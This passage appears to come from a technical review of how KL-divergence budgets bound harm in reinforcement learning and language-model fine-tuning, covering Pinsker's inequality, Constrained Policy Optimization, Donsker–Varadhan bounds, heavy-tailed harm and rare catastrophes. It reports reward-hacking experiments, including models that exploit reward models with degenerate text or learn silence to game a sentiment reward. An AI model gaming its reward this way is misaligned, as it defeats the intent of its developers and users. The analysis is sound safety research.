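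Pinsker's inequality also gives the same bound whether the limit is on KL(P‖Q) or KL(Q‖P), because total variation distance is symmetric. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, uses this symmetry to switch from one direction to the other without weakening its guarantee of improvement. But when a harmful event has a low base rate, the probability it can reach depends considerably on the direction. With a base rate of 1%, a limit of 1 nat on KL(Q‖P) allows the event to reach 36%, while the same limit on KL(P‖Q) allows 65%. Pinsker's bound of 72% is correct for both, so it cannot be used to show that limiting KL(Q‖P) is safer here.

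### Pinsker's inequality in safe reinforcement learning

Despite this looseness, Pinsker's inequality is the usual link between a KL limit and a safety guarantee in reinforcement learning. The best-known example is *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). Its algorithm, CPO, trains an agent to collect reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost below a limit. In the paper's experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside a safe zone.

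CPO improves the policy in small updates. Each update searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit and whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over states, is at most δ. The estimates use states that the current policy visits. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, so its real cost can exceed the estimate. The KL limit is meant to bound this error.

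The bound has three steps. Achiam and colleagues first show that the states the two policies visit cannot differ by more than a multiple of the total variation distance between their choices of action, averaged over states. That multiple grows with the length of time the agent looks ahead, because a small difference in each action accumulates. They then use Pinsker's inequality to replace the total variation distance in each state by the square root of half the KL divergence. Finally, since the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, they can use the average KL divergence, which the algorithm controls. The result is

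cost of the new policy ≤ limit + √(2δ) · γε / (1−γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies future costs once for each step of delay. The quantity ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from taking the new policy's actions instead of the old policy's.

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. With these values, the worst violation the formula allows is about 5,600 times ε. For comparison, a cost of 1 per step adds up to at most 200 with this discount factor, and the cost limits in the circle tasks were 5 or 10. The formula guarantees a violation of at most 10 only if ε is below 0.0018, which means the new policy's actions could not raise the expected future cost by even 0.002 in any state. This is implausible for robots running near the edge of a safe zone, so the guarantee is nearly vacuous at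 these settings.

With γ = 0.995, the agent looks ahead about 200 steps. If the two policies diverged by 0.01 nats at every step, then by the chain rule their records over 200 steps would diverge by 2 nats, where Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous.

In practice, CPO exceeded its cost limit by far less than its worst-case bound allows. It kept the cost close to the limit in every task, while a standard method that adjusts a penalty on the cost during training often overshot or undershot. A fixed penalty did worse still. For a simulated four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to very high costs, and a penalty of 5 led the robot to collect no reward at all. These results support constraining the cost directly, but they do not support the worst-case bound, because it would also have allowed much larger violations.

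Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that CPO may exceed its cost limit in practice. Adding the KL term from the bound to the cost would provably prevent this, but the penalty is large when γ is close to 1, and the steps it allows may be very small. CPO therefore uses a plain KL limit. To leave a margin, it also adds to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

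The base distribution also plays a different role in CPO than in a KL budget. The reference at each update is the previous policy, and the only evidence that it is safe is the cost the algorithm has just measured. The limit of 0.01 nats applies to each update separately, so after several hundred updates the policy can be very far from the first one. Repeated measurement keeps the cost down, which works for costs common enough to show up in each batch of experience (50,000 or 100,000 steps in these experiments).

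### Later uses of the same bound

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the bound to catastrophic failure. The cost is 1 if the agent fails, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost is the probability of failure. The paper's upper bound on that probability after each update contains the same term, √(2δ) · γε/(1−γ)², plus terms for sampling error and for deliberate overestimation of the risk. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this term alone is 1,400 times ε, so ε must be below 0.0007 for the term to be less than 1. In the paper's robot simulations, the failure rate was up to 50% lower than with earlier methods. But the agent also used a learned estimate of each action's risk and drew another action if the risk was too high, so it is unclear how much the KL limit contributed.

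Other researchers have adapted the bound to different kinds of cost. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reuses CPO's inequalities, but its bound has an additional term because the algorithm's last step, fitting the neural network, ignores the cost constraint. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) limits the highest cost at any moment of an episode instead of the total, and derives a version without discounting for episodes of fixed length. *ACPO* (2023) deals with long-run average costs. CPO's inequality is trivial there because it divides by (1−γ)², which is zero without discounting. The paper therefore derives a new inequality that depends on how quickly the process mixes, which roughly means how soon its state stops depending on where it started.

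Long horizons remain a problem. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO's worst-case bound to a constraint on unusually high costs, but notes that the new bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ also shrinks. It also notes that the bound, like CPO's, omits the error from estimating costs on a limited number of episodes.

Recent training methods often keep the argument but drop its constants. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves worst-case limits on constraint violations, using Pinsker's inequality to replace total variation with KL. Its training method, however, replaces the explicit divergence limit with a clipped objective, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set factor. The paper notes that earlier work avoids the theoretical constants because they can be so large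 that the agent learns little besides satisfying the constraint.

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* makes another common substitution. Its guarantee of improvement depends on the largest KL divergence over all prompts, but the algorithm limits the average over a batch because the maximum is impractical to compute. The KL divergence on an individual prompt can therefore exceed the limit.

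## Bounding expected harm with the Donsker–Varadhan formula

The ceiling on an event's probability also bounds the average of any harm score with a known maximum. But many harms, such as money lost or people injured, have no obvious maximum. For these, the Donsker–Varadhan formula bounds expected harm using the budget K and the distribution of harm under P. The bound is finite only if large harms become rare quickly enough under P.

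### The formula and its proof

Write E_P and E_Q for averages under P and Q. For any function f that assigns a number to each output,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(f)].

The proof needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Multiply the probability of each output under P by exp(f) and normalize:

P_f(y) = P(y) · exp(f(y)) / Z, with Z = E_P[exp(f)].

The log-likelihood ratio between Q and P_f is log(Q(y)/P(y)) − f(y) + log Z. Averaging it under Q gives

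KL(Q‖P_f) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f] + log Z.

The left side is at least zero, so rearranging gives the formula. If Z is infinite, the formula still holds but gives no finite bound, because its right side is infinite.

The gap between the two sides is KL(Q‖P_f), where P_f is P reweighted by exp(f), so the two sides are equal when Q = P_f. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2016), in *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements*, express the KL divergence as the largest value that E_Q[f] − log E_P[exp(f)] can take over all functions f. They use this to bound how far, on average, a reported value exceeds the true one when an analyst takes many measurements and reports the one that looks most interesting.

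### A ceiling on expected harm

To bound harm, set f = λh for some number λ above zero and divide by λ. For every Q within the budget,

E_Q[h] ≤ (K + log E_P[exp(λh)]) / λ.

Every λ > 0 gives a valid bound on expected harm, and the tightest of these bounds is the minimum of the right side over λ. A small λ makes K/λ large, while a large λ gives the worst outcomes too much weight in the average under P.

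In the help-desk example, the harm scores are 0, 0, 1 and 100, so E_P[exp(λh)] = 0.79 + 0.20 · e^λ + 0.01 · e^(100λ). With the budget of 0.21 nats, λ = 0.01 gives a bound of 23 and λ = 0.1 gives 56. The lowest bound is 12.8, at λ = 0.0267. This is lower than the earlier ceiling of 13.5 because it uses the whole distribution of the scores, not only their mean and maximum.

No smaller bound is possible, because tilting P towards harm attains this one. Let Q_λ be P reweighted by exp(λh) and normalized. Q_λ equals P at λ = 0, and its KL divergence from P rises with λ. At the λ where the divergence equals K, the Donsker–Varadhan formula with f = λh is an equality for Q_λ, so the expected harm under Q_λ equals the bound. In the example, this Q_λ is nearly the same as the worst case for the leaked address alone, except that it lowers the probability of the overstated reply slightly less than those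 of the two harmless ones.

There are two exceptions. If the budget is large enough for some Q to make the maximum harm certain, the ceiling is that maximum. For some distributions P, E_P[exp(λh)] becomes infinite as λ increases, before KL(Q_λ‖P) reaches the budget. The ceiling still holds then, and distributions within the budget can get arbitrarily close to it, but none reaches it.

For a small increase in the KL budget, the bound on expected harm rises by about 1/λ per extra nat, where λ is the minimizing value. At λ = 0.0267, an additional 0.01 nats raises the bound by about 0.37.

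For a yes/no harm, where h is 1 for outputs in H and 0 otherwise, the formula recovers the exact event ceiling. In this case E_P[exp(λh)] = 1 − p + p · e^λ, and tilting P produces the worst-case Q from the previous section. For p = 0.01 and K = 0.1, the bound is smallest at λ = 2.16, where it equals (0.1 + 0.074)/2.16 = 0.081, as before.

A system that pursues a reward tilts P towards high-reward outcomes rather than harmful ones, so it reaches the upper bound on expected harm only if reward and harm increase together.

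### How the ceiling depends on the distribution of harm

As with the rescaled help-desk scores, a harm between 0 and L with mean m under P can average at most L times the event ceiling at p = m/L. A harm that equals L with probability m/L and is otherwise zero reaches this limit, so it has the highest ceiling of any harm with the same mean and maximum. If every output does exactly 1 unit of harm, no budget can raise the average. If one output in 100 does 100 units and the rest do none, the average is also 1, but a budget of 0.1 nats can raise it to 8.1.

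Harm without a maximum can still have a ceiling if extreme values are rare enough. A harm score is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if

E_P[exp(λ(h − m))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ,

which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The bound on the increase in expected harm is then K/λ + λσ²/2. It is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, which gives

E_Q[h] ≤ m + σ√(2K).

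The bound m + σ√(2K) is exact for normally distributed harm. Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean by λσ² without changing its variance, and the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of λ²σ²/2 nats from the original. Any score between 0 and L is sub-Gaussian with σ = L/2, so the bound becomes m + L√(K/2), where the second term is L times Pinsker's bound on total variation distance.

The same mathematics applies to a reward, and there the square root matches experiments. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the learned reward rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that no training algorithm can beat this growth rate when the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base model. Mroueh also warns against assuming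 that rewards are bounded, since most reward models output a single unbounded number.

Exponential tails are heavier than normal ones but still light by the usual definition. If harm has an exponential distribution with mean 1 under P, tilting produces another exponential distribution with a larger mean μ, and the KL divergence is μ − 1 − log μ. For large budgets, μ therefore grows about as fast as K rather than √K. For a related class of distributions, called sub-gamma, Jiao and colleagues bound the increase in expected harm by σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures how slowly the tail falls.

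The table gives the ceiling on expected harm for four base distributions, all with mean 1.

| Harm under the base distribution | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.45 | 2.41 | 5.47 |
| Exponential | 1.52 | 3.15 | 13.6 |
| 10 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 2.57 | 6.89 | 10 |
| Power law: P(h above t) = 1/(4t²) for t ≥ ½ | none | none | none |

Even in the normal case, the mildest row, a large budget allows a large increase in average harm. With 10 nats, the average harm under Q can be 4.5 standard deviations above the base mean, a level that the base exceeds about once in 260,000 outputs.

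### Heavy-tailed harm has no ceiling

A harm score is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. E_P[exp(λh)] is then infinite for every positive λ, and so is the bound. No better inequality could give a finite bound from the KL budget alone. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves in Theorem 1 that, for any heavy-tailed base distribution with a finite mean, any budget above zero and any number M, some distribution within the budget has a mean above M.

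They prove this by constructing such a distribution. Choose a constant c and a threshold t much larger than c. Raise the total probability of outcomes above t to c/t by multiplying them all by the same factor, and scale down everything below t to compensate. If the base mean is zero, the new mean is then at least about c, because a share c/t of the outcomes exceeds t. The KL divergence is at most about

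(c/t) · log(1/P(h above t)).

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so this KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, while the mean stays at c or above. Since c was arbitrary, no positive KL budget bounds the mean.

Take a harm score with P(h above t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1. Its mean is 2, and the base exceeds 10,000 once in 100 million outputs. When it does, the average harm is 20,000. Now let Q give these outcomes a total probability of 0.005, keeping their relative proportions, and multiply the probability of all other outcomes by 0.995. The KL divergence is

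0.005 · log(0.005/0.00000001) + 0.995 · log(0.995) ≈ 0.061 nats,

and the mean harm rises to about 102.

A much smaller divergence can produce the same increase in mean harm. If Q assigns probability 0.00005 to outcomes above one million, the mean is again about 102, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. With the original divergence of 0.061 nats, Q can instead assign a probability of about 0.002 to outcomes above 100 million, which raises the mean harm to over 400,000.

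The ceilings on individual events still hold. In the first version of the example, the probability of harm above 10,000 rises from one in 100 million to 0.5%, which is exactly the event ceiling for 0.061 nats. The average harm has no limit because the possible harm grows faster than the ceiling on its probability falls. The increase is also hard to notice, since a sample of 100 outputs of Q would contain no outcome above 10,000 about 60% of the time.

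Theorem 2 shows that for light-tailed distributions, a KL budget does bound the mean, and the mean approaches the base mean as the budget shrinks to zero. The Donsker–Varadhan bound gives the same result directly, because E_P[exp(λh)] is finite for some λ > 0, which is enough for a finite upper bound.

Theorem 3 extends the result from scores to language models. Kwa and colleagues show that a model can produce a small change in the distribution of scores without a much larger divergence in its choice of tokens. They multiply the probability of every reply with a score above t by one factor and that of every other reply by another. The relative probabilities of replies with the same score do not change, so by the chain rule the divergence between the distributions of replies equals the divergence between the distributions of scores. The model then generates each token with its conditional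 probability under the new distribution of replies.

The score in their paper is a learned reward, which they split into true utility and error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is light-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no divergence from the base model and no more utility. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Similarly, if harm itself is heavy-tailed under P, a KL budget puts no limit on expected harm.

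A harm h can have a heavy tail even when its variance is finite. If h is lognormal, meaning that log h is normal, every positive power of h has a finite average, but E_P[exp(λh)] is still infinite. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, show that for any KL budget above zero, some distributions within that divergence of a lognormal, a power law or a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution have an infinite mean. Their examples from financial and engineering risk include the severity of solar particle events, which can endanger spacecraft crews. They also point out that the shape of a tail is hard to estimate from limited data. A developer who has seen only moderate harms from the base system therefore has little evidence that the tail is light.

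How light the tail must be depends on the divergence. Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities*, list bounds for several divergences side by side. With the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1 under P, a finite variance of harm is enough:

|E_Q[h] − E_P[h]| ≤ √(χ²(Q‖P) · Var_P[h]).

In the first power-law example, Q has a KL divergence of 0.061 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 2,500, because it makes the extreme outcomes 500,000 times as likely. A limit on chi-squared or Rényi divergence would exclude such a Q, but is a stronger restriction than a KL budget.

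### Are learned rewards heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models in 2024, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

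Samples of this size provide almost no information about outcomes rarer than one in tens of thousands, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. (The paper reports 0.026, but its inputs give 0.019.) In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, a policy can achieve a large gain with almost no divergence. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

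To show what happens when the tail is heavy, they also trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with a KL target of 0.5 nats. They added a heavy-tailed error to the reward that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Partway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the text consisted largely of that word, and the reward exceeded one billion. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would have prevented this, and they do not claim that such failures are inevitable.

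Later work has mostly agreed that ordinary reward scores are light-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for. To study heavy tails, the researchers raised the reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model first rose during training and then collapsed, while the training reward kept rising.

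In another experiment, they trained a model to exploit a reward model's weaknesses. The reward model read the policy's raw token numbers instead of its text, so meaningless sequences could score highly. With a KL penalty, the rewards developed a noticeably heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This doesn't contradict the earlier tests, because the Donsker–Varadhan bound depends on the tail under the base distribution, and these rewards came from the trained policy. A tail heavier than normal can also still be light, as the exponential distribution shows.

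None of these tests measures harm, and light-tailed rewards are weak evidence that the losses an AI system can cause are also light-tailed. A reward model's scores come from a network that may rarely output extreme values, whereas financial returns, an example Kwa and colleagues give, are heavy-tailed.

### What a physical cap changes

Real harm has an upper limit because the world is finite. A language model with a limited context also has finitely many possible outputs, so their scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

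If harm is capped at L, E_P[exp(λh)] is finite for every λ, so the upper bound on expected harm is finite too. The bound still depends on L. The table uses the power law from the example, with a base mean of 2 and a budget of 0.061 nats, and counts any harm above L as L.

| Cap L | Ceiling from the mean and cap alone | Ceiling from the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 175 | 53 |
| 1 million | 8,300 | 2,900 |
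| 10 billion | 39 million | 16 million |

The base distributions in the three rows differ only in outcomes that occur less than once in 100 million outputs, so no realistic test could tell them apart. Yet the ceiling grows by a factor of 300,000 from the top row to the bottom. It grows nearly in proportion to the cap because the probability that Q can give to the worst outcomes falls only slowly as they become rarer.

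A physical cap on harm therefore makes the bound finite, but the bound is useful only if the cap is close to the harms that the base system ordinarily causes. Some systems have such a cap by design. For example, an agent that can spend at most $500 from an account cannot lose more than that through the account, whatever its distribution of outputs. The KL budget then only has to limit how often the system reaches the cap.

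Choosing a cap for mathematical convenience is riskier. Kruse and colleagues note that truncating the base distribution always leaves the cut-off somewhat arbitrary. Capping the harm score has a similar problem, because the resulting bound applies to the capped score and not to the harm. Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to limit its losses beyond the clipping point. If a developer caps the harm score at one million dollars, the bound counts a loss of a billion dollars as a loss of one million.

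### Distributionally robust optimization and entropic value at risk

Operations researchers use the same ceiling in distributionally robust optimization. A planner has an estimated distribution of future losses but doesn't fully trust it, and chooses the decision with the smallest expected loss under the worst distribution near the estimate. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) treats the case in which "near" means within a KL divergence of r. If r = K and the loss is the harm h, the worst expected loss is the ceiling on E_Q[h]. The survey also describes a version from control theory in which an imaginary adversary may change the distribution of random disturbances arbitrarily but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence.

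The planner and the developer use the ceiling for different purposes. The planner is unsure of their distribution and uses r to express how much error seems plausible. The developer controls the budget, and their system searches for high-reward outputs within it.

In finance, this ceiling on expected harm is called the entropic value at risk. For a loss h under P and a confidence level 1 − α, it is the minimum over λ > 0 of (log(1/α) + log E_P[exp(λh)]) / λ. Setting α = e^(−K) makes log(1/α) equal to K, so a KL budget of K corresponds to a confidence level of 1 − e^(−K). That level is 9.5% for a budget of 0.1 nats, 95% for 3 nats and 99% for 4.6 nats.

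Conditional value at risk gives a simple lower bound on the maximum expected harm under a KL budget of K nats. At level 95%, it is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Kruse and colleagues identify it as the worst expected loss when no likelihood ratio may exceed a fixed constant. At level 1 − e^(−K), that constant is e^K. Any Q that respects this limit has a KL divergence of at most K, so the maximum under the KL budget is at least as high. With 3 nats, an optimizer can therefore raise expected harm at least to the average of the worst 5% of the base system's outcomes.

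For exponentially distributed harm with mean 1, the average of the worst 5% is 4, and the ceiling on expected harm under the KL budget is 5.7. For the power law with mean 2, the average of the worst 5% is about 9, but the KL budget gives no ceiling.

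## Why the guarantee is weak for rare catastrophes

An upper bound on expected harm can be too high for two reasons. The inequality may be loose, allowing more harm than any distribution within the KL budget could cause, in which case a better derivation can lower the bound. Or the bound may be exact, because some distribution within the budget does cause that much harm, in which case only further assumptions can lower it.

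The guarantee is weak for rare events mainly because even the exact ceiling is far above the base rate. Take a harm with a base rate of one in a million and a budget of 0.01 nats. Pinsker's inequality gives a ceiling of 7.1% on the harm's probability. The exact ceiling, which is the highest probability the budget allows, is 0.16%. That is 45 times lower than Pinsker's ceiling but still about 1,600 times the base rate.

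### What it costs to make a rare event more likely

When q is above p, the second term of the binary KL, (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p)), is negative, but it never subtracts more than q nats. Raising the probability of an event from p to q therefore costs about

q · log(q/p) nats.

The KL divergence needed to raise a rare event's probability to a target q is roughly proportional to q, but it grows only logarithmically as the event becomes rarer under the base distribution. Raising a one-in-a-million event to 1% takes 0.082 nats. Raising a one-in-a-billion event to 1% takes 0.151 nats, and raising the one-in-a-million event to 2% takes 0.178. Making the event a thousand times rarer therefore adds less to the divergence than doubling the target probability does.

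The KL divergence is low because it is an average over Q, the system's own output distribution. Suppose the system samples from the base distribution 99% of the time and produces only harmful outputs the other 1%. If harmful outputs have a probability of one in a million under the base, they are now about 10,000 times as likely, a log-likelihood ratio of 9.2 nats. They make up only 1% of outputs, so they add 0.092 nats to the average. All other outputs are 1% less likely than before, which subtracts 0.010 nats. The total is about 0.082 nats, so the system is close to the base distribution by this measure, and an observer who sees 50 of its outputs has a 60% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

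The same averaging lets an agent concentrate its divergence in a rare situation, as it could with a budget averaged over prompts. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) proves a related result for predictors trained on data from one behaviour policy. When only the divergence over a whole episode is known, the bound on the prediction error after a particular history grows as one over the square root of that history's probability, so it is vacuous for sufficiently rare histories. In one of the paper's examples, the training divergence shrinks towards zero, but the learned action is certain to cause a failure that is impossible under the ideal action.

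### A one-in-a-million harm

The table gives the exact ceiling for a base rate of one in a million. The last column shows how much the same budget could raise the probability of a desirable behavior that the base system shows half the time.

| K (nats) | Ceiling on q | Rise over the base rate | Most that a 50% event can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000014 | 0.001% | 10-fold | 50.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1,600-fold | 57% |
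| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12,000-fold | 72% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 95,000-fold | 100% |
| 10 | 76% | 760,000-fold | 100% |

If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, a KL budget of 13.8 nats or more lets that chance rise to 100%, so the bound is vacuous. Limiting the rise to tenfold requires a budget of about 0.000014 nats, and the required budget shrinks in proportion to the base rate. At 0.000014 nats, an observer would need about 150,000 independent replies to reach odds of 8 to 1 that the system is not the base model. A system that close to the base model can hardly be more useful than it.

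The guarantee improves very little as the catastrophe becomes rarer under the reference distribution. With a KL budget of 1 nat, the catastrophe's probability under the new distribution can still be as high as 9.5% for a one-in-a-million event, 5.9% for one in a billion and 4.3% for one in a trillion.

Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, call the Donsker–Varadhan duality "not useful" for rare events. They point out that relative errors usually matter more than absolute ones for such events. The probabilities often fall exponentially as a system grows, they note, but a KL bound does not fall with them.

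Suppose a catastrophe requires six safeguards to fail at once, and each fails independently 10% of the time under the base, so p is one in a million. If optimization changes the behaviour of each safeguard by at most 0.1 nats and the failures stay independent, each safeguard fails at most 26% of the time and all six fail together at most 0.03% of the time. But the KL ceiling for the total divergence of 0.6 nats is 6%. With twelve safeguards and 1.2 nats, the base rate is a million times lower, yet the ceiling is still 5%. The ceiling is this high because the total KL divergence does not rule out a Q under which the safeguards fail together.

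### Repeated use and severity

People use a deployed system many times. At the base rate of one in a million, a thousand independent uses have a 0.1% chance of producing at least one catastrophe. If the rate rises to 0.16%, the most that a budget of 0.01 nats per use allows, the chance is 79%. The same increase would take a service that handles a million requests a day from about one catastrophe a day to about 1,600.

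A single budget for all thousand uses gives much better protection. If their joint distribution stays within 0.01 nats of the base, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most 0.8%. But the average divergence per use is then only 0.00001 nats, which allows no more improvement than the first row of the table.

The expected loss is q times the size of the loss, so greater severity makes the problem worse. If the catastrophe costs $1 billion, the expected loss per use is $1,000 under the base, but it can reach $1.6 million with a budget of 0.01 nats and $95 million with 1 nat. The ceiling rises steeply with severity, as it did with the caps on power-law harm. If the catastrophe is a million times rarer and a million times worse, the expected loss under the base is the same, but the ceiling at 1 nat is about 450,000 times higher.

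### How large KL budgets are in practice

Published KL values for language models are far above 0.01 nats per reply. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and measured its divergence from a reference model. With a KL penalty, the divergence was 9.2 using an ordinary reward model and 11.6 using one adjusted to avoid overrating outputs. Without the penalty, the values were 192.6 and 114.0, respectively.

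*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task and a Pythia model of the same size, with a larger reward model standing in for true quality. Under a standard training method with a KL penalty, the larger model's score peaked at a divergence of about 100, then fell while the learned reward kept rising.

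Best-of-n sampling uses less divergence, at most log n − (n−1)/n nats. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which studies reward hacking with ideas from economics, selects among up to 256 samples, for a divergence of at most 4.5 nats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used up to 10,000 samples, for at most 8.2 nats. Cohen and colleagues enforced fixed budgets of 10 and 20 nats on chats of 256 tokens.

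The next table treats all these values as nats and gives the highest rate of harm each would allow if a developer knew nothing else about the system. Several of the values are averages over prompts, so their ceilings apply to the rate of harm over the same mix of prompts.

| System | KL (nats) | Harms that could become certain | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 256, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* | up to 4.5 | 1 in 95 or more common | 38% |
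| Best of 10,000, Monteiro Paes and colleagues | up to 8.2 | 1 in 3,700 or more common | 64% |
| KL penalty, ordinary reward, Xu and colleagues | 9.2 | 1 in 9,900 or more common | 71% |
| Smaller fixed budget, Cohen and colleagues | 10 | 1 in 22,000 or more common | 76% |
| KL penalty, adjusted reward, Xu and colleagues | 11.6 | 1 in 109,000 or more common | 87% |
| Larger fixed budget, Cohen and colleagues | 20 | 1 in 485 million or more common | 100% |
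| Peak of true quality, Ono and colleagues | about 100 | 1 in 10⁴³ or more common | 100% |

These bounds use only the KL figure, and a system's actual risk may be lower. Best-of-256, for instance, never makes any output more than 256 times as likely, so it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most 0.026%. That 256-fold cap cannot be derived from the KL figure alone.

Developers rarely choose these budgets with catastrophes in mind. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe KL as a proxy for how much of the base model's general ability remains after training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats K as a limit on optimization pressure and asks where true reward stops rising. The KL divergence at that point can be far too large for the harm bound to be useful. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the model with a divergence of 114 did best of the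 four. Its summaries were preferred to a human summary 40.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the model at 9.2 and 7.2% for the model at 192.6.

Training also tends to concentrate KL divergence near the start of a reply. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds this pattern on mathematics problems, where training shifts probability towards particular opening words. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the agents that used most of their KL budget early were playing a teacher and were rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They learned to say nothing. Once they had switched to silence, continuing it added little divergence, because a base model that has just seen several empty replies assigns high probability to another.

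*The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate larger ones, limits how much of the KL budget a single token can use by applying the per-token average limit to every prefix of the text. With an average limit of 0.01 nats, the tenth token can use at most 0.1 nats, but the thousandth can still use 10.

### Does a KL penalty keep unlikely outcomes "very unlikely"?

Cohen and colleagues claim in their introduction that if very bad outcomes are unlikely under the base policy, a penalty on KL(proposed policy‖base policy) "ensures they remain very unlikely". The rest of their paper is about base policies that are less safe than the people they imitate, but the claim is doubtful even for a perfectly trustworthy base policy.

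The highest probability that a KL budget allows for an outcome goes to zero as the outcome's base rate p goes to zero, but extremely slowly. With a budget of 1 nat, it drops below 1% only when p is below about 10⁻⁴⁶. Particular strings of text can be that improbable. The high-reward token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a probability of about e^(−1340) under the base model, so a budget of 1 nat would keep it below 0.1%. But a kind of harm, such as giving dangerous advice, includes an enormous number of possible strings, and its total probability will usually be far higher than that of any one of them.

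Cohen and colleagues use the claim as a comparison, and it holds up better that way. They contrast KL with measures that can stay small while an almost impossible action becomes common. For example, a limit of 0.01 on total variation distance would let any event, however rare, gain a percentage point of probability. They also prove that, under such a limit, the only actions that gain probability are the ones that maximize the agent's objective, even when the base is the trusted policy itself. A KL limit is better, but with the budgets of 10 and 20 nats in their experiments, it would not keep a one-in-a-million outcome unlikely.

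### Does the optimizer aim at the harm?

One objection to all these figures is that they describe a policy that uses its whole budget to cause the harm, which real optimizers don't do. This objection has some merit. In the help-desk example, nearly three quarters of the divergence went into making replies more cheerful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two standard reinforcement learning methods gained much less reward than their KL divergence would have allowed, so much of the divergence went into changes that weren't needed to gain that reward.

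An optimizer that changes its behaviour a little everywhere has a much smaller effect on rare events. Suppose a score is standard normal under the base, and harm occurs when it exceeds 4.75, which happens once in a million outputs. A policy that shifts the whole distribution upwards gives the following harm rates.

| K (nats) | Policy aims only at the harm | Policy shifts the whole score |
|---|---|---|
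| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.0008% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.042% |
| 10 | 76% | 39% |

With 0.01 nats, the shift only doubles the harm rate. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019) give a general reason for this in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, where they study how much the probability p of a rare event changes, in relative terms, when a model's parameters change slightly. The standard bound grows as 1/√p, which is 1,000 for a one-in-a-million event, and they call it "rather useless" because they expect the true sensitivity to be around 1. Their own bound covers every event of a given probability, and for a shift in the mean of this normal distribution it is √(2 log(1/p)), or 5.3 for a one-in-a-million event. But it applies only when the developer knows which parameters can change and how they affect the outputs, and a KL budget alone does not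 restrict the optimizer to such shifts.

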